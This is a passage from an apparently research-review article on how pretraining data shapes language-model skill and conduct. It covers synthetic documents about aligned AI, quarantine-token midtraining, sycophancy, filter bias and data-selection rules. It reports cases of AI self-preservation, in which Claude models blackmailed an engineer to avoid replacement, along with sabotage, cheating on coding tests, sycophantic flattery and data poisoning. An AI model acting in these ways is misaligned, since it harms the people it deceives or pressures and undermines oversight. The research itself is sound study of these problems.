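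The pattern did not hold in conversation. OpenAI ran seven conversational tests, including a deception test based on real ChatGPT conversations and one in which the model could blackmail a person who threatened to replace it. On five tests, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples scored about the same. The model trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test, while the one trained on bad examples did better on a set of difficult decisions affecting people's well-being.

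Both models did at least as well as the untouched one on every conversation test, which suggests that the subject of the documents mattered more than the behaviour they described. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment failures, in either form, may make the topic more prominent to a model, so it learns good conduct faster during reinforcement learning. The documents may instead have taught the models to recognise a safety test, in which case better scores might not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

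In the last group of tests, the models acted as agents. Some tests gave them opportunities to break rules secretly, and others included programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies largely agree on the one test they share. Both found that good examples improve answers to written questions about AI systems, and that the effect extends to questions without matching documents. Tice and colleagues did not test their models as agents because the models were too weak. OpenAI's results therefore cast doubt mainly on how well answers to written questions predict other behaviour, and less on the original measurements.

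Still, the gap between good and bad examples was smaller for OpenAI even on the shared questions. Late timing alone is unlikely to explain this, because the 6.9-billion-parameter models responded strongly to documents added at the end of base training. The absolute amount of text doesn't explain it well either, because those late additions came to about 500 million tokens, not much more than OpenAI's 340 million.

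The documents' share of the training data may matter more. The smaller models had trained on about 550 billion tokens in total. OpenAI does not give a figure for its model, but pretraining runs now commonly use trillions of tokens. Lu and colleagues found that the benefit of 500 million tokens of safety text almost disappeared in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion. If the same holds for conduct in these scenarios, OpenAI would have needed considerably more documents.

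Another difference is that OpenAI trained on the synthetic documents alone, whereas the late stage in the earlier study mixed them equally with ordinary midtraining text. A model trained only on articles about AI might learn to produce such articles without connecting them to its role as an assistant, but neither group varied the mixture to test this.

Post-training is probably the most important difference. OpenAI's models went through reinforcement learning and reasoned before they answered, while the smaller models did neither. A model that answers at once has to rely on its learned expectations of how an AI behaves, but those expectations matter less when a model can first reason about the consequences. OpenAI found that conduct on most of the conversation tests improved as reinforcement learning went on, by more than any difference between good and bad examples.

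### A positive result from Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a larger benefit in a test that lets the model act. They were investigating why, in a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Most of the safety training for those models had consisted of ordinary conversations without agentic tools. They concluded that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

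To change those expectations, the researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems that live up to it. The stories did not describe blackmail or copy the test scenarios, and many were about events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. Training on a large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit persisted after subsequent reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

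This is better evidence of generalisation than the multiple-choice results, because the training text was much less like the test. It also conflicts less with OpenAI's findings than it appears to from the headline numbers. Blackmail was one of the two conversation tests in OpenAI's experiment on which good and bad examples led to clearly different results, and the good examples led to better results there too.

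The type of document may explain some of the remaining difference. Anthropic's documents describe a named character and give its reasons at length. Kutasov and colleagues found that fine-tuning on conversations in which the AI simply resisted temptation lowered the average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%, while fine-tuning on conversations that also included ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. But the documents OpenAI used also explain why the AI made its choice, so the presence of reasons cannot explain the whole difference.

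Anthropic trained for good conduct after training on its documents, while OpenAI deliberately left such training out. A description of good character might have little effect until later training connects it to the assistant. Kutasov and colleagues did not report testing stories about badly behaved AI systems, so their results can't rule out OpenAI's suggestion that any text about alignment would have helped. They are also unsure which features of the stories mattered.

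### Confining bad behaviour to a marked context

Better expectations about AI did not protect models against harmful fine-tuning. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all four developed emergent misalignment, including the one trained on good examples.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prevent this by telling the model in advance how to interpret bad training data. They invented a word, the quarantine token, that appeared nowhere in the model's earlier training. They wrote documents about AI systems that misbehave as part of safety research when this token is present and behave well otherwise. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on 300 million tokens of these documents and an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

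After a round of ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on dangerous advice with the quarantine token in the instructions, then tested it without the token. It gave dangerous advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model without the special midtraining. Across six broader tests of misconduct, the average rate fell from 41% to 17%. The model still learned harmless features of the same data, such as answering in German, so it had not ignored everything it learned under the token.

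The documents describe AI systems doing harm, yet they improved the model's conduct, and part of this benefit did not depend on the harmful content. Some control documents described an AI that talked about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge whenever the token was present, and others described one that the token did not affect. These controls reduced broad misconduct by 13 percentage points on average, while the documents about unsafe behaviour reduced it by 20. The model may have learned mainly that its behaviour when the token is present is unusual and need not apply elsewhere.

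Adding documents reduced misconduct up to 300 million tokens, but at 1.8 billion tokens the rate of dangerous advice was 38%, compared with 26% for the 300-million-token model in the same series. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn the description of bad behaviour more readily than the condition attached to it. The settings chosen for the 120-billion-parameter model worked poorly for a smaller model and gave mixed results for a larger one.

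The separation between the two contexts was incomplete. Instructions that placed the assistant "in quarantine mode" without using the special token raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%. Words such as "sandbox" and "simulation" had a similar but weaker effect.

Inoculation prompting is a simpler method that leaves the base model unchanged. It adds an instruction to give harmful advice during the harmful fine-tuning, so that the harmful behaviour becomes tied to the instruction. In O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, it reduced dangerous advice more than the special midtraining did and reduced broader misconduct by about the same amount. A developer who can use such a prompt would therefore gain little from the current quarantine documents.

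### Where sycophancy begins

Some bad conduct may come less from descriptions of AI in the training data than from how people and assistants talk in it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Researchers have usually blamed preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. They used three tests, which measured whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, whether it adopts the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table averages their results over the three models.

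| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protecting self-image | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

At the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

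These figures are good evidence that preference training is not the only cause, but weaker evidence that pretraining data is one. On the test of self-image, the base models reached about 60% of the final score, and nearly all of the remaining increase had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Base models also abandoned correct answers most often, but they produced more malformed responses, so some of that may be incompetence. The scores could also change a lot between stages. In the smallest model, the rate of abandoning correct answers fell to 24.5% after midtraining and rose to 53.4% after supervised fine-tuning.

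Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's activations associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly samples of text activated it. In all three model families, pretraining text scored lowest and the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning. High-scoring examples often had a cheerful tone and described named people. The measure is only suggestive, because the researchers derived the direction from conversations about opinions, and web pages may score low because they aren't conversations.

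This study did not include retraining a model with different pretraining text, so its results do not measure that text's data value for sycophancy. Human preferences may also have entered through the fine-tuning data, much of which came from other companies' models that had already gone through preference training.

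## What developers optimise, and whose judgement is built in

Developers measure capability carefully when they choose pretraining data, but their published reports describe very little measurement of safety at that stage. Their scores also depend on human judgements about which text counts as good and which as toxic.

### Skill inside the optimiser, safety outside

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues warn that a mixture dominated by narrow or biased sources may make later safety training harder. Their formal objective is the model's loss on held-out text and does not include this concern.

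Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a more detailed objective. Poolside builds models for programming, and it chose the data for one of them with a tool called AutoMixer. The method resembles the one used for Olmo 3. Poolside divided its corpus into more than 50 groups, trained about 60 small models on different mixtures of them, and fitted a separate equation for each of five abilities: coding, mathematical reasoning, scientific knowledge, common sense and general knowledge. AutoMixer searches for the mixture x that maximises

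w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + w₅f₅(x) − λD(x, x₀)

Here fⱼ(x) is the predicted score for one ability and wⱼ is the weight Poolside gives it. D measures how far x has moved from x₀, Poolside's hand-made starting mixture, and λ sets the penalty for moving.

Compared with the hand-made mixture, the optimised mixture raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score on one set of programming problems by 43% and on school mathematics by 41% in a trial. Scores on four tests that Poolside groups under common sense fell by about 1 to 7%. The company calls this unsurprising given the objectives it chose. The final mixture was 31% raw code and 0.7% books.

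None of the five terms measures safety. Poolside could add a term for toxic output without further training runs by testing the same 60 models for it. No developer appears to have reported such a term, but many publish nothing about how they choose their mixtures.

Poolside rates web pages on a scale from 0 to 5. A page scores 1, "clearly harmful", if severe logical errors, toxic patterns or misinformation make it harmful to training. Toxicity therefore lowers a page's score because of its supposed effect on the model's ability, not on the model's conduct. A useless page scores 0, lower than a harmful one.

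Reflection AI dealt with safety in a separate step. It accepted a change to Beam's data if the change lowered the loss on held-out web pages and code without destabilising training or hurting other test results. Separate automated filters removed sexual content and personal information. Keeping the steps apart is defensible because the developer doesn't have to decide how much skill to give up for a given amount of safety. But the developer then doesn't measure how the two affect each other, so it would not notice if the safety filter discarded text that is useful for skill or the quality filter favoured toxic text.

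### What the records leave out

Reflection AI publishes token counts for each stage of its quality filtering. For English web pages, simple rules reduced 47 trillion tokens to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier reduced those to 6.7 trillion. The company describes its safety filtering in one paragraph, without giving amounts, thresholds or effects, and says that future filtering will target individual harms.

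OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models with public weights, is just as brief on this point. OpenAI says it filtered the data for harmful content, particularly knowledge that poses a biosecurity hazard, by reusing filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o. It does not say how much text the filters removed, or what the models would have known without them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The larger model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had made no such cut, and they conclude that the cut had no substantial effect. The two models may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cut, but the conclusion is plausible if the datasets were repetitive.

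Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found similar vagueness in a wider survey of 55 technical reports on language models. They identified eight methods for keeping harmful text out of pretraining data, ranging from word lists and toxicity classifiers to unspecified "safety policies". Most developers had not released what others would need to reproduce their filtering. For ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of any such method.

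A developer may have filtered its pretraining data without reporting it, and a report that mentions filtering is only weak evidence that the filtering worked. Safety scores for the finished assistant don't show how well it worked either. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests, but it also went through extensive safety training, so outsiders can't tell how much the pretraining filters contributed. Anthropic's experiment on weapons-related text is a rare case in which a developer trained models with and without a filter and published the difference.

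### Who decides what is toxic

A toxicity classifier such as Perspective reproduces the judgement of the people who labelled its training examples. A 2021 study by Maarten Sap and others, cited in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), found that Perspective's scores align with the attitudes of conservative, white, female annotators, who tended to perceive African American dialects as more toxic. A developer who filters with such scores will probably discard some harmless text because of its dialect.

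Some labels now come from language models instead. Maini and colleagues took their reference safety scores from GPT-4o-mini, which also gave a short justification for each score. These scores depend on the instructions the researchers wrote and on whatever preferences OpenAI had trained into the model.

Different toxicity filters also select different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied several to sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a classifier called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier that the Allen Institute for AI had used for its Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did, although it flagged enough sentences in total to have matched 81% of them.

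The researchers also tried two word lists. The most frequent matches on the obscenity list used for C4 were mostly sexual terms. Those on a hate speech list included "slave", "blacks" and even "married to".

### Whose writing counts as good

The judgement in a quality filter comes mainly from whoever chose the reference texts. For GPT-3, an early large language model, OpenAI scored web pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books, and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. Reddit users therefore helped set the standard with their votes. According to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite, 71% of Reddit users in 2016 were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

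Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers suited the purpose because a school's location links its students' writing to census data. The researchers then ran a regression on the average scores of 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

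Larger schools and schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. On a 100-point scale, doubling local home values raised a school's expected score by about 1 point, as did quadrupling the number of students. The expected gap between an entirely urban county and an entirely rural one was about 7 points. Together, the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

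An article's subject mattered much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those using words such as "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The main regression on schools did not include subject matter, so some of the advantage of richer areas may come from what their students write about. The sample was also not representative, because it covered only schools that used a particular website template.

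The researchers then compared the filter with other standards of quality:

- Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores.
- On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question was a far better predictor.
- Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays tended to score lower than fan fiction.

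Newer filters also differ in how they rate quality. Reflection AI tested two widely used classifiers on a small set of pages it had chosen for their difficulty, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement with the company's labels scores 1, the DCLM classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu scored 0.52.

The company's own classifier scored 0.91. It had learned from a language model's ratings, which the company had checked against the same pages. This agreement had some practical value. Models trained on text ranked by DCLM would have needed 1.35 times as much compute as those trained on text ranked by the company's classifier to reach the same loss on held-out web pages.

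### Whose pages filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied a much wider range of writers. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page about the site's creator, and extracted the interests, occupations and locations mentioned there. They then ran ten filters on a random page from each site. Six filters measured quality, and four estimated whether the page was in English.

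Subject matter again had some of the strongest effects, which carried over to occupations. With a filter based on pages linked from Reddit, keeping only the top tenth of pages would retain 43% of those by game developers. Removing only the bottom tenth would discard 31% of those by home inspectors. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on five of the six quality filters.

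Nearly all the filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, even on the same subject. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse. They also found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and how the filters scored its pages.

The clearest geographical differences came from the language filters. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some low-scoring pages were partly in another language, but the filters also misclassified English passages full of product names, personal names or places outside the main English-speaking countries.

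Stranisci and Hardmeier studied text about people rather than text by them. They identified the people named in five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones, such as African Americans.

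| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Hate-speech list | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Dolma classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality, Reddit links | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

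Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text systematically make women less visible. With each of the first five filters, either Western or post-colonial women lost the largest share of mentions. But the differences were tiny with Perspective, and the hate-speech list removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women.

The effect on the corpus as a whole was also small. The obscenity list would, by these figures, lower women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filter based on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7%. A developer who applied both would therefore probably get a higher share than in the raw web pages.

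The harm filters removed more mentions of some groups than of others. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering. The study covers only people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page, and it does not show how filtering affects writing by members of these groups. However, Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that filtering by word list disproportionately removes text by and about minority groups.

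The same experiment shows why a quality filter cannot replace a toxicity filter. The filter based on Reddit links kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the harm filters had flagged, so the share of flagged sentences rose by about a quarter. This is consistent with Longpre and colleagues' finding that toxic documents tend to score well for quality.

### Different goals, poor measures and disagreement about harm

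Critics of developers' data choices often combine three claims that need different evidence. One is that developers and the public want different things. Training reports are good evidence of what developers reward, but none of these studies asked the public what it prefers. Poolside could reasonably reply that its customers want a model that writes good code.

The claim is more convincing where the harm falls on other people. For example, held-out loss and coding scores would not measure harm to the victims of a model's misuse.

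The studies of excluded writers are only indirect evidence of a conflict with the public interest. They show whose text a filter removes, but they did not train models on the filtered text to test whether those models serve the excluded writers worse. Lucy and colleagues also note that some writers may prefer that developers not train on their work.

There is much better evidence that some measures fail by the developer's own standards. A developer who wants English text gains nothing by discarding English pages about Asian companies, and one who wants accurate text gets little help from a filter that scores reliable and unreliable news alike. Poolside found that its earlier rules and classifiers had excluded many high-quality pages. Its new scoring method recovered about a third of them.

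Safety measures can be poor proxies too. *MixtureVitae* (2025) compares four pretraining datasets by training a model on 300 billion tokens from each with the same procedure. The table shows the percentage of test prompts on which each model produced an unsafe answer, according to automated classifiers. ToxiGen tests for hateful text, and the other two tests consist of requests that a model should refuse.

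| Test | MixtureVitae | Comma | Common Corpus | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 8.1 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 10.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 28.2 | 24.7 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| AdvBench | 86.9 | 92.1 | 70.6 | 85.8 |

MixtureVitae looks safest on ToxiGen and least safe on Do-Not-Answer, while Common Corpus looks least safe on ToxiGen and safest on AdvBench. Four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern, but a developer who chose among them by ToxiGen alone could easily pick the wrong one for reducing compliance with harmful requests.

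The remaining claim is that reasonable people disagree about what is harmful, and that a more accurate classifier would not resolve this. The differences Sap and others found among annotators are direct evidence of the disagreement. The small overlap between toxicity classifiers is weaker evidence, because the classifiers may make different mistakes. A better test would be to have several groups of people label the same pages under the same instructions, then check whether their differences remained after discussion.

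Where such differences remain, more than one utility is defensible, as Diehl and Wilson argue for data valuation in general. Some people would want a filter to remove the sentences about pornographic actors, for example, while others would object that removing them would erase a group of women from the record. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that removing such text is not necessarily bad.

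## Choosing data when the two values disagree

A developer may know that a page improves a model's skill but worsens its conduct. What to do with the page then depends on how the developer combines the two values and on whether there are options besides keeping or deleting it.

### Three rules for the same five documents

The five invented documents from earlier show how much the rule can matter. The textbook had a value of 5 for capability and 0 for harmlessness, the forum quarrel 2 and −4, the moderation guide 1 and 3, the spam −1 and −1, and the violent novel 4 and −2. Suppose the corpus has room for all five and their values add up.

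A developer could give each document one weighted score, with weight w on capability and 1 − w on alignment, and keep every document that scores above zero. The novel scores 4w − 2(1 − w), or 6w − 2, so it passes when w is above 1/3. The quarrel scores 6w − 4 and passes when w is above 2/3. The textbook and the guide pass at any weight between 0 and 1, and the spam never passes.

The developer could instead apply a per-document threshold, first removing every document with a negative harmlessness value and then ranking the rest by capability. Only the textbook and the guide remain.

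Another option is to limit the total harm and choose the data that most improves capability within that limit. If total harmlessness must be at least 0, the guide's 3 points offset the novel's −2, so both can be included.

| Rule | Documents kept | Capability | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, w below 1/3 | Textbook, guide | 6 | 3 |
| Weighted score, w from 1/3 to 2/3 | Textbook, guide, novel | 10 | 1 |
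| Weighted score, w above 2/3 | Textbook, guide, novel, quarrel | 12 | −3 |
| No document below 0 | Textbook, guide | 6 | 3 |
| Total of at least 0 | Textbook, guide, novel | 10 | 1 |

Under the per-document threshold, the developer gives up 4 points of capability that it could have had while keeping the total at or above 0. This loss occurs only when there is room for both the novel and the guide that offsets it. With room for only two documents, the developer chooses the textbook and the guide under either safety rule.

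The weighted score and the total limit can pick the same documents, as they do here for middling weights, but their results can differ when the pool changes. If a new web crawl adds ten more novels with the same values as the first, each scores 1 at w = 0.5, so the developer keeps them all and total harmlessness falls from 1 to −19. The total limit would not let the developer add even one. To get the same protection from a weighted score, the developer would have to recalculate w whenever the pool changed.

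Changing priorities can be expensive under either rule. Tamine and colleagues point out that if changing the weight changes the highest-ranked documents, a developer who has already trained on the old selection may have to train again. Tightening the total limit from 0 to 2, which excludes the novel, may also require retraining.

### When the stricter rule is right

A total limit relies on the assumption that good documents can make up for bad ones. This is reasonable for mild insults, because toxic output is measured as a rate, which more polite text can lower. It makes little sense for working instructions for a weapon, since no number of moderation guides would remove that knowledge from the model. Adding more data doesn't always weaken the effect of harmful text either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025),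 the number of planted documents needed to compromise a model stayed almost the same as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

The total is also misleading when values aren't additive. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested how many facts a model remembered from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25% or less of its training text, and improved steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still remembered almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. The researchers argue that a model uses its limited capacity for whatever reduces its overall prediction error most, so rare facts aren't worth storing until they become common enough.

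Suppose ten sources each hold a tenth of the text on some hazardous subject, and a model learns the subject only if it trains on at least eight of them. Adding any one source to a clean corpus does no harm, and removing any one from the full set changes nothing because nine remain. Each source's measured value is therefore zero under both tests, and so is the estimated total harm, although a model trained on all ten learns the subject. A per-document threshold on these measured values would fail too. A threshold works here only if the developer judges each document by its content, for example with a classifier that recognises the subject.

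The text that replaces removed data also affects what a model learns. Gu and colleagues found that models could memorise more biographies in total when trained on a random subset of the collection, with each remaining biography repeated more often. A developer who removed half of the text on a hazardous subject and repeated the other half might therefore teach the model more about that subject.

Poor measurement is another reason to use the stricter per-document rule. A limit on total harm favours documents with high capability value and low estimated harm, so it tends to select those whose harm the developer has underestimated. If the novel's true harmlessness were −4 instead of −2, the three chosen documents would total −1 and break the limit. The per-document rule would have excluded the novel on either figure. But small errors can also change that rule's result for documents near the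 threshold. The textbook's harmlessness is exactly 0, so a tiny error could exclude the most useful document in the corpus.

Rathi and Radford tested how much such errors matter by randomly reversing some of the labels from their medical classifier. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They suggest that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold so that it removes more text. In their tests, stricter filtering brought larger models closer to losing only medical skill, though it also lowered performance generally. However, they ran this test with their best classifier, so it does not show how well lowering the threshold works with a poor one.

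### Judging a change by several outcomes

Matlin and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids adding up document values. They define the value of a change to the data as

Δ_f(a | θₜ, m, Bₜ)

Here a is the change, such as removing a source, and f is the metric. θₜ is the model at step t of training, m is the current data mixture (w in the original notation), and Bₜ is the remaining training budget. Because the model, mixture and remaining budget change during training, the text that has contributed most so far may not be the best text to train on next.

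They argue that developers should test every change for its effects on the target ability, neighbouring abilities, safety and general language prediction. The developer sets limits on the unwanted effects in advance, and a gain on one measure does not excuse an unacceptable loss on another. This resembles the total limit, with further limits for skill, but the developer measures the outcomes on a trained model instead of summing them over documents. Roland and colleagues similarly list eight objectives for methods that control dangerous abilities, including skill, resistance to tampering and memory requirements, and conclude that no single metric can replace them.

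Setting separate limits requires a value judgement, just as choosing w does. Someone has to decide how large a rise in toxicity is unacceptable, and a developer may decide differently from the people insulted by its model's answers. But outsiders can understand and dispute a limit such as "no more than one extra toxic answer per thousand" more easily than a weight of 0.6.

Matlin and colleagues mainly argue that developers should use attribution to discover properties of useful text, then turn those properties into criteria that work on new corpora without further attribution. For example, if the most helpful pages for reasoning turned out to share a way of organising an argument, a classifier could detect that structure elsewhere. They report no new experiments, but they say their position fails if criteria found through attribution do not beat selection by perplexity or by ordinary classifiers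 on new corpora. The comparison must use equal total compute, including the compute spent on discovering the criteria.

This condition tests attribution and doesn't affect the case for judging several outcomes. Even if a simple classifier selects text just as well, a developer might still have good reason to set separate limits for skill and safety. Their sample protocol also falls short of their own argument, because it lists limits only for capability. It allows at most a half-point loss of accuracy and a 1% rise in perplexity. A developer who followed it would have to add limits for toxic output and other behavior.

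### Matching the action to the text

Besides keeping or dropping a document, a developer can change it or change how a model trains on it. Suppose masking the worst scenes in the violent novel lowers its capability value from 4 to 3 and raises its alignment value from −2 to 0. The novel then passes the per-document threshold, and the strict rule yields a capability of 9, only 1 less than under the total limit. Better treatment of mixed documents can therefore greatly reduce the capability lost to a strict rule.

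The experiments support different actions for different kinds of text.

| Action | Text it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Toxic posts, up to about a tenth of the mix, if effective post-training follows | A more toxic base model |
| Drop | Specific hazardous facts | Some related science |
| Mask tokens | Toxic passages on otherwise useful pages | A classifier that labels each sentence or token |
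| Rewrite | Harmful pages on subjects worth knowing about | Generating a large amount of new text |
| Tag | Toxic text | Weaker protection if tags come late or a user leaves them out |
| Add counterexamples | Accounts of misbehaving AI | New text, and up to 4 points of benchmark accuracy |
| Move to a later stage | Rewritten harmful pages and refusals | Weaker control through tags |
| Reserve for a restricted model | Dual-use science | Extra training or model parts, and checks on users |

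The case for keeping toxic posts comes from Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment, which used one model size and one source. Masking has better support as a general treatment for toxicity, because it can teach a model to recognise abuse without training it to produce it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They trained a one-billion-parameter Olmo model on its last 4 billion tokens of pretraining, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that a toxicity filter had rejected. They trained one version on these documents normally. For another, they kept the whole documents in the input but left possibly or definitely toxic sentences out of the loss.

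The version with ordinary training produced significantly more toxic text than any other. The masked version was better at recognising toxicity, even compared with the version trained to predict the toxic sentences. Training only on the harmless sentences from the same documents did not improve recognition, so the model needed to see the toxic ones. The advantage of masking persisted after instruction tuning. Masking had no measurable effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text, whereas penalising the toxic sentences made it worse at predicting even harmless Reddit posts.

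Removing text is better than masking it when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of hazardous facts, as in the biology experiments in *Deep Ignorance*, because masking still lets the model see the text. Rathi and Radford's largest models needed about four times as much medical fine-tuning text to regain the lost skill after token removal as after masking.

Tags can identify a text's source instead of coming from a toxicity classifier, as in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). Starting a prompt with Wikipedia's web address made the models trained this way write less toxic text. But the address had a similar effect on a model with standard pretraining, so part of the benefit may come from the prompt rather than the training tags.

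Rewriting suits a page whose subject a model should understand but whose attitude it should not copy. It requires generating a lot of text. Maini and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to produce more than 100 billion tokens of rewritten text. Adding counterexamples can require much less text. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of good and bad examples in total, but they got most of the benefit by adding only 500 million tokens of good examples in midtraining. The benefit is clearest when models answer written questions about AI, and OpenAI's tests give little reason to expect it in agents.

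The evidence on timing applies mainly to rewritten pages and refusals. Sam and colleagues fine-tuned their models on school mathematics and then tested them on harmful requests. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that started training on the rewritten pages and refusals after the first 20% of pretraining. When the researchers used warning tags to steer generation, introducing this data from the start worked best. The models trained on the most safety text were not consistently safer, so timing seems to matter as well as quantity. These results don't support saving raw harmful text for later, and in Tice and colleagues' experiments, stories of misbehaving AI did the most damage when they came late.

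For dual-use science, Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in pretraining, so a developer could train the filtered model first and then teach a copy the missing subject. Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM with a simpler way of doing this, which trains a model on filtered text and then adds a small LoRA adapter for each restricted subject. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the adapters matched filtering about as closely as GRAM did. They worked less well when several were active at once or when half of the training data had no labels.

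### A test a developer could afford

A new block of text may not behave like the text in these experiments, but a developer can test it without pretraining a large model from scratch. One way is to take a checkpoint near the end of pretraining and train several copies, changing only how the block is used. For toxic forum posts, one copy would train on the posts unchanged, another on the same posts with the toxic sentences masked, and another on the same amount of harmless text from the same forum. Without the third copy, the developer could not separate the effect of the toxic sentences from that of forum writing in general.

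The developer would test every copy for skill, toxic output and recognition of toxicity, then give all of them the same post-training and repeat the tests. For a hazardous subject, the safety test would be an exam on the subject and an attempt to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The developer would test at both points because text can have opposite effects before and after post-training, as 4chan posts did.

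Each run in the Reddit experiment took at most 36 hours on four A100 processors, so three copies with three runs each would need at most about 1,300 processor-hours before post-training. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 processor-hours on faster H100s. Small paired runs from scratch are a reasonable alternative for testing what happens when a model never sees the text.

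Matlin and colleagues recommend at least three runs with different random choices, but three may be too few to enforce a tight limit. With three runs per copy, two averages must differ by about 2.3 times the ordinary variation between runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If accuracy typically varies by half a point from run to run, the test can reliably detect only differences of more than about a point. Finding no significant difference also does not show that the loss is below half a point. Ruling out a loss that large would take about seven runs per copy, even if the two averages were identical.

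The developer should write down the measures and limits before seeing the results, since it is easy afterwards to find a utility that favours the preferred data. Matlin and colleagues suggest recording the hypothesis, checkpoint, attribution method and outcome of each test, including failures. A useful public record would also give the exact utility, including any weights or limits, the kind and amount of text removed, and what replaced it. Most developers now report far less. For hazardous subjects, the developer could publish token counts and broad categories without naming the documents, because a precise list would help anyone looking for them.

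### Where small-scale results mislead

Even small models' ranking of datasets can depend on an arbitrary setting. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 versions of pretraining data that differed in their sources, filtering or removal of duplicates. They trained small models on each version and compared the resulting ranking with one from larger models, whose settings they tuned separately for each version. In one comparison, slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, reversed the order of two datasets.

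A simplified picture of a single training step shows why. If η is the learning rate, the test loss changes by approximately

−ηa + ½η²b

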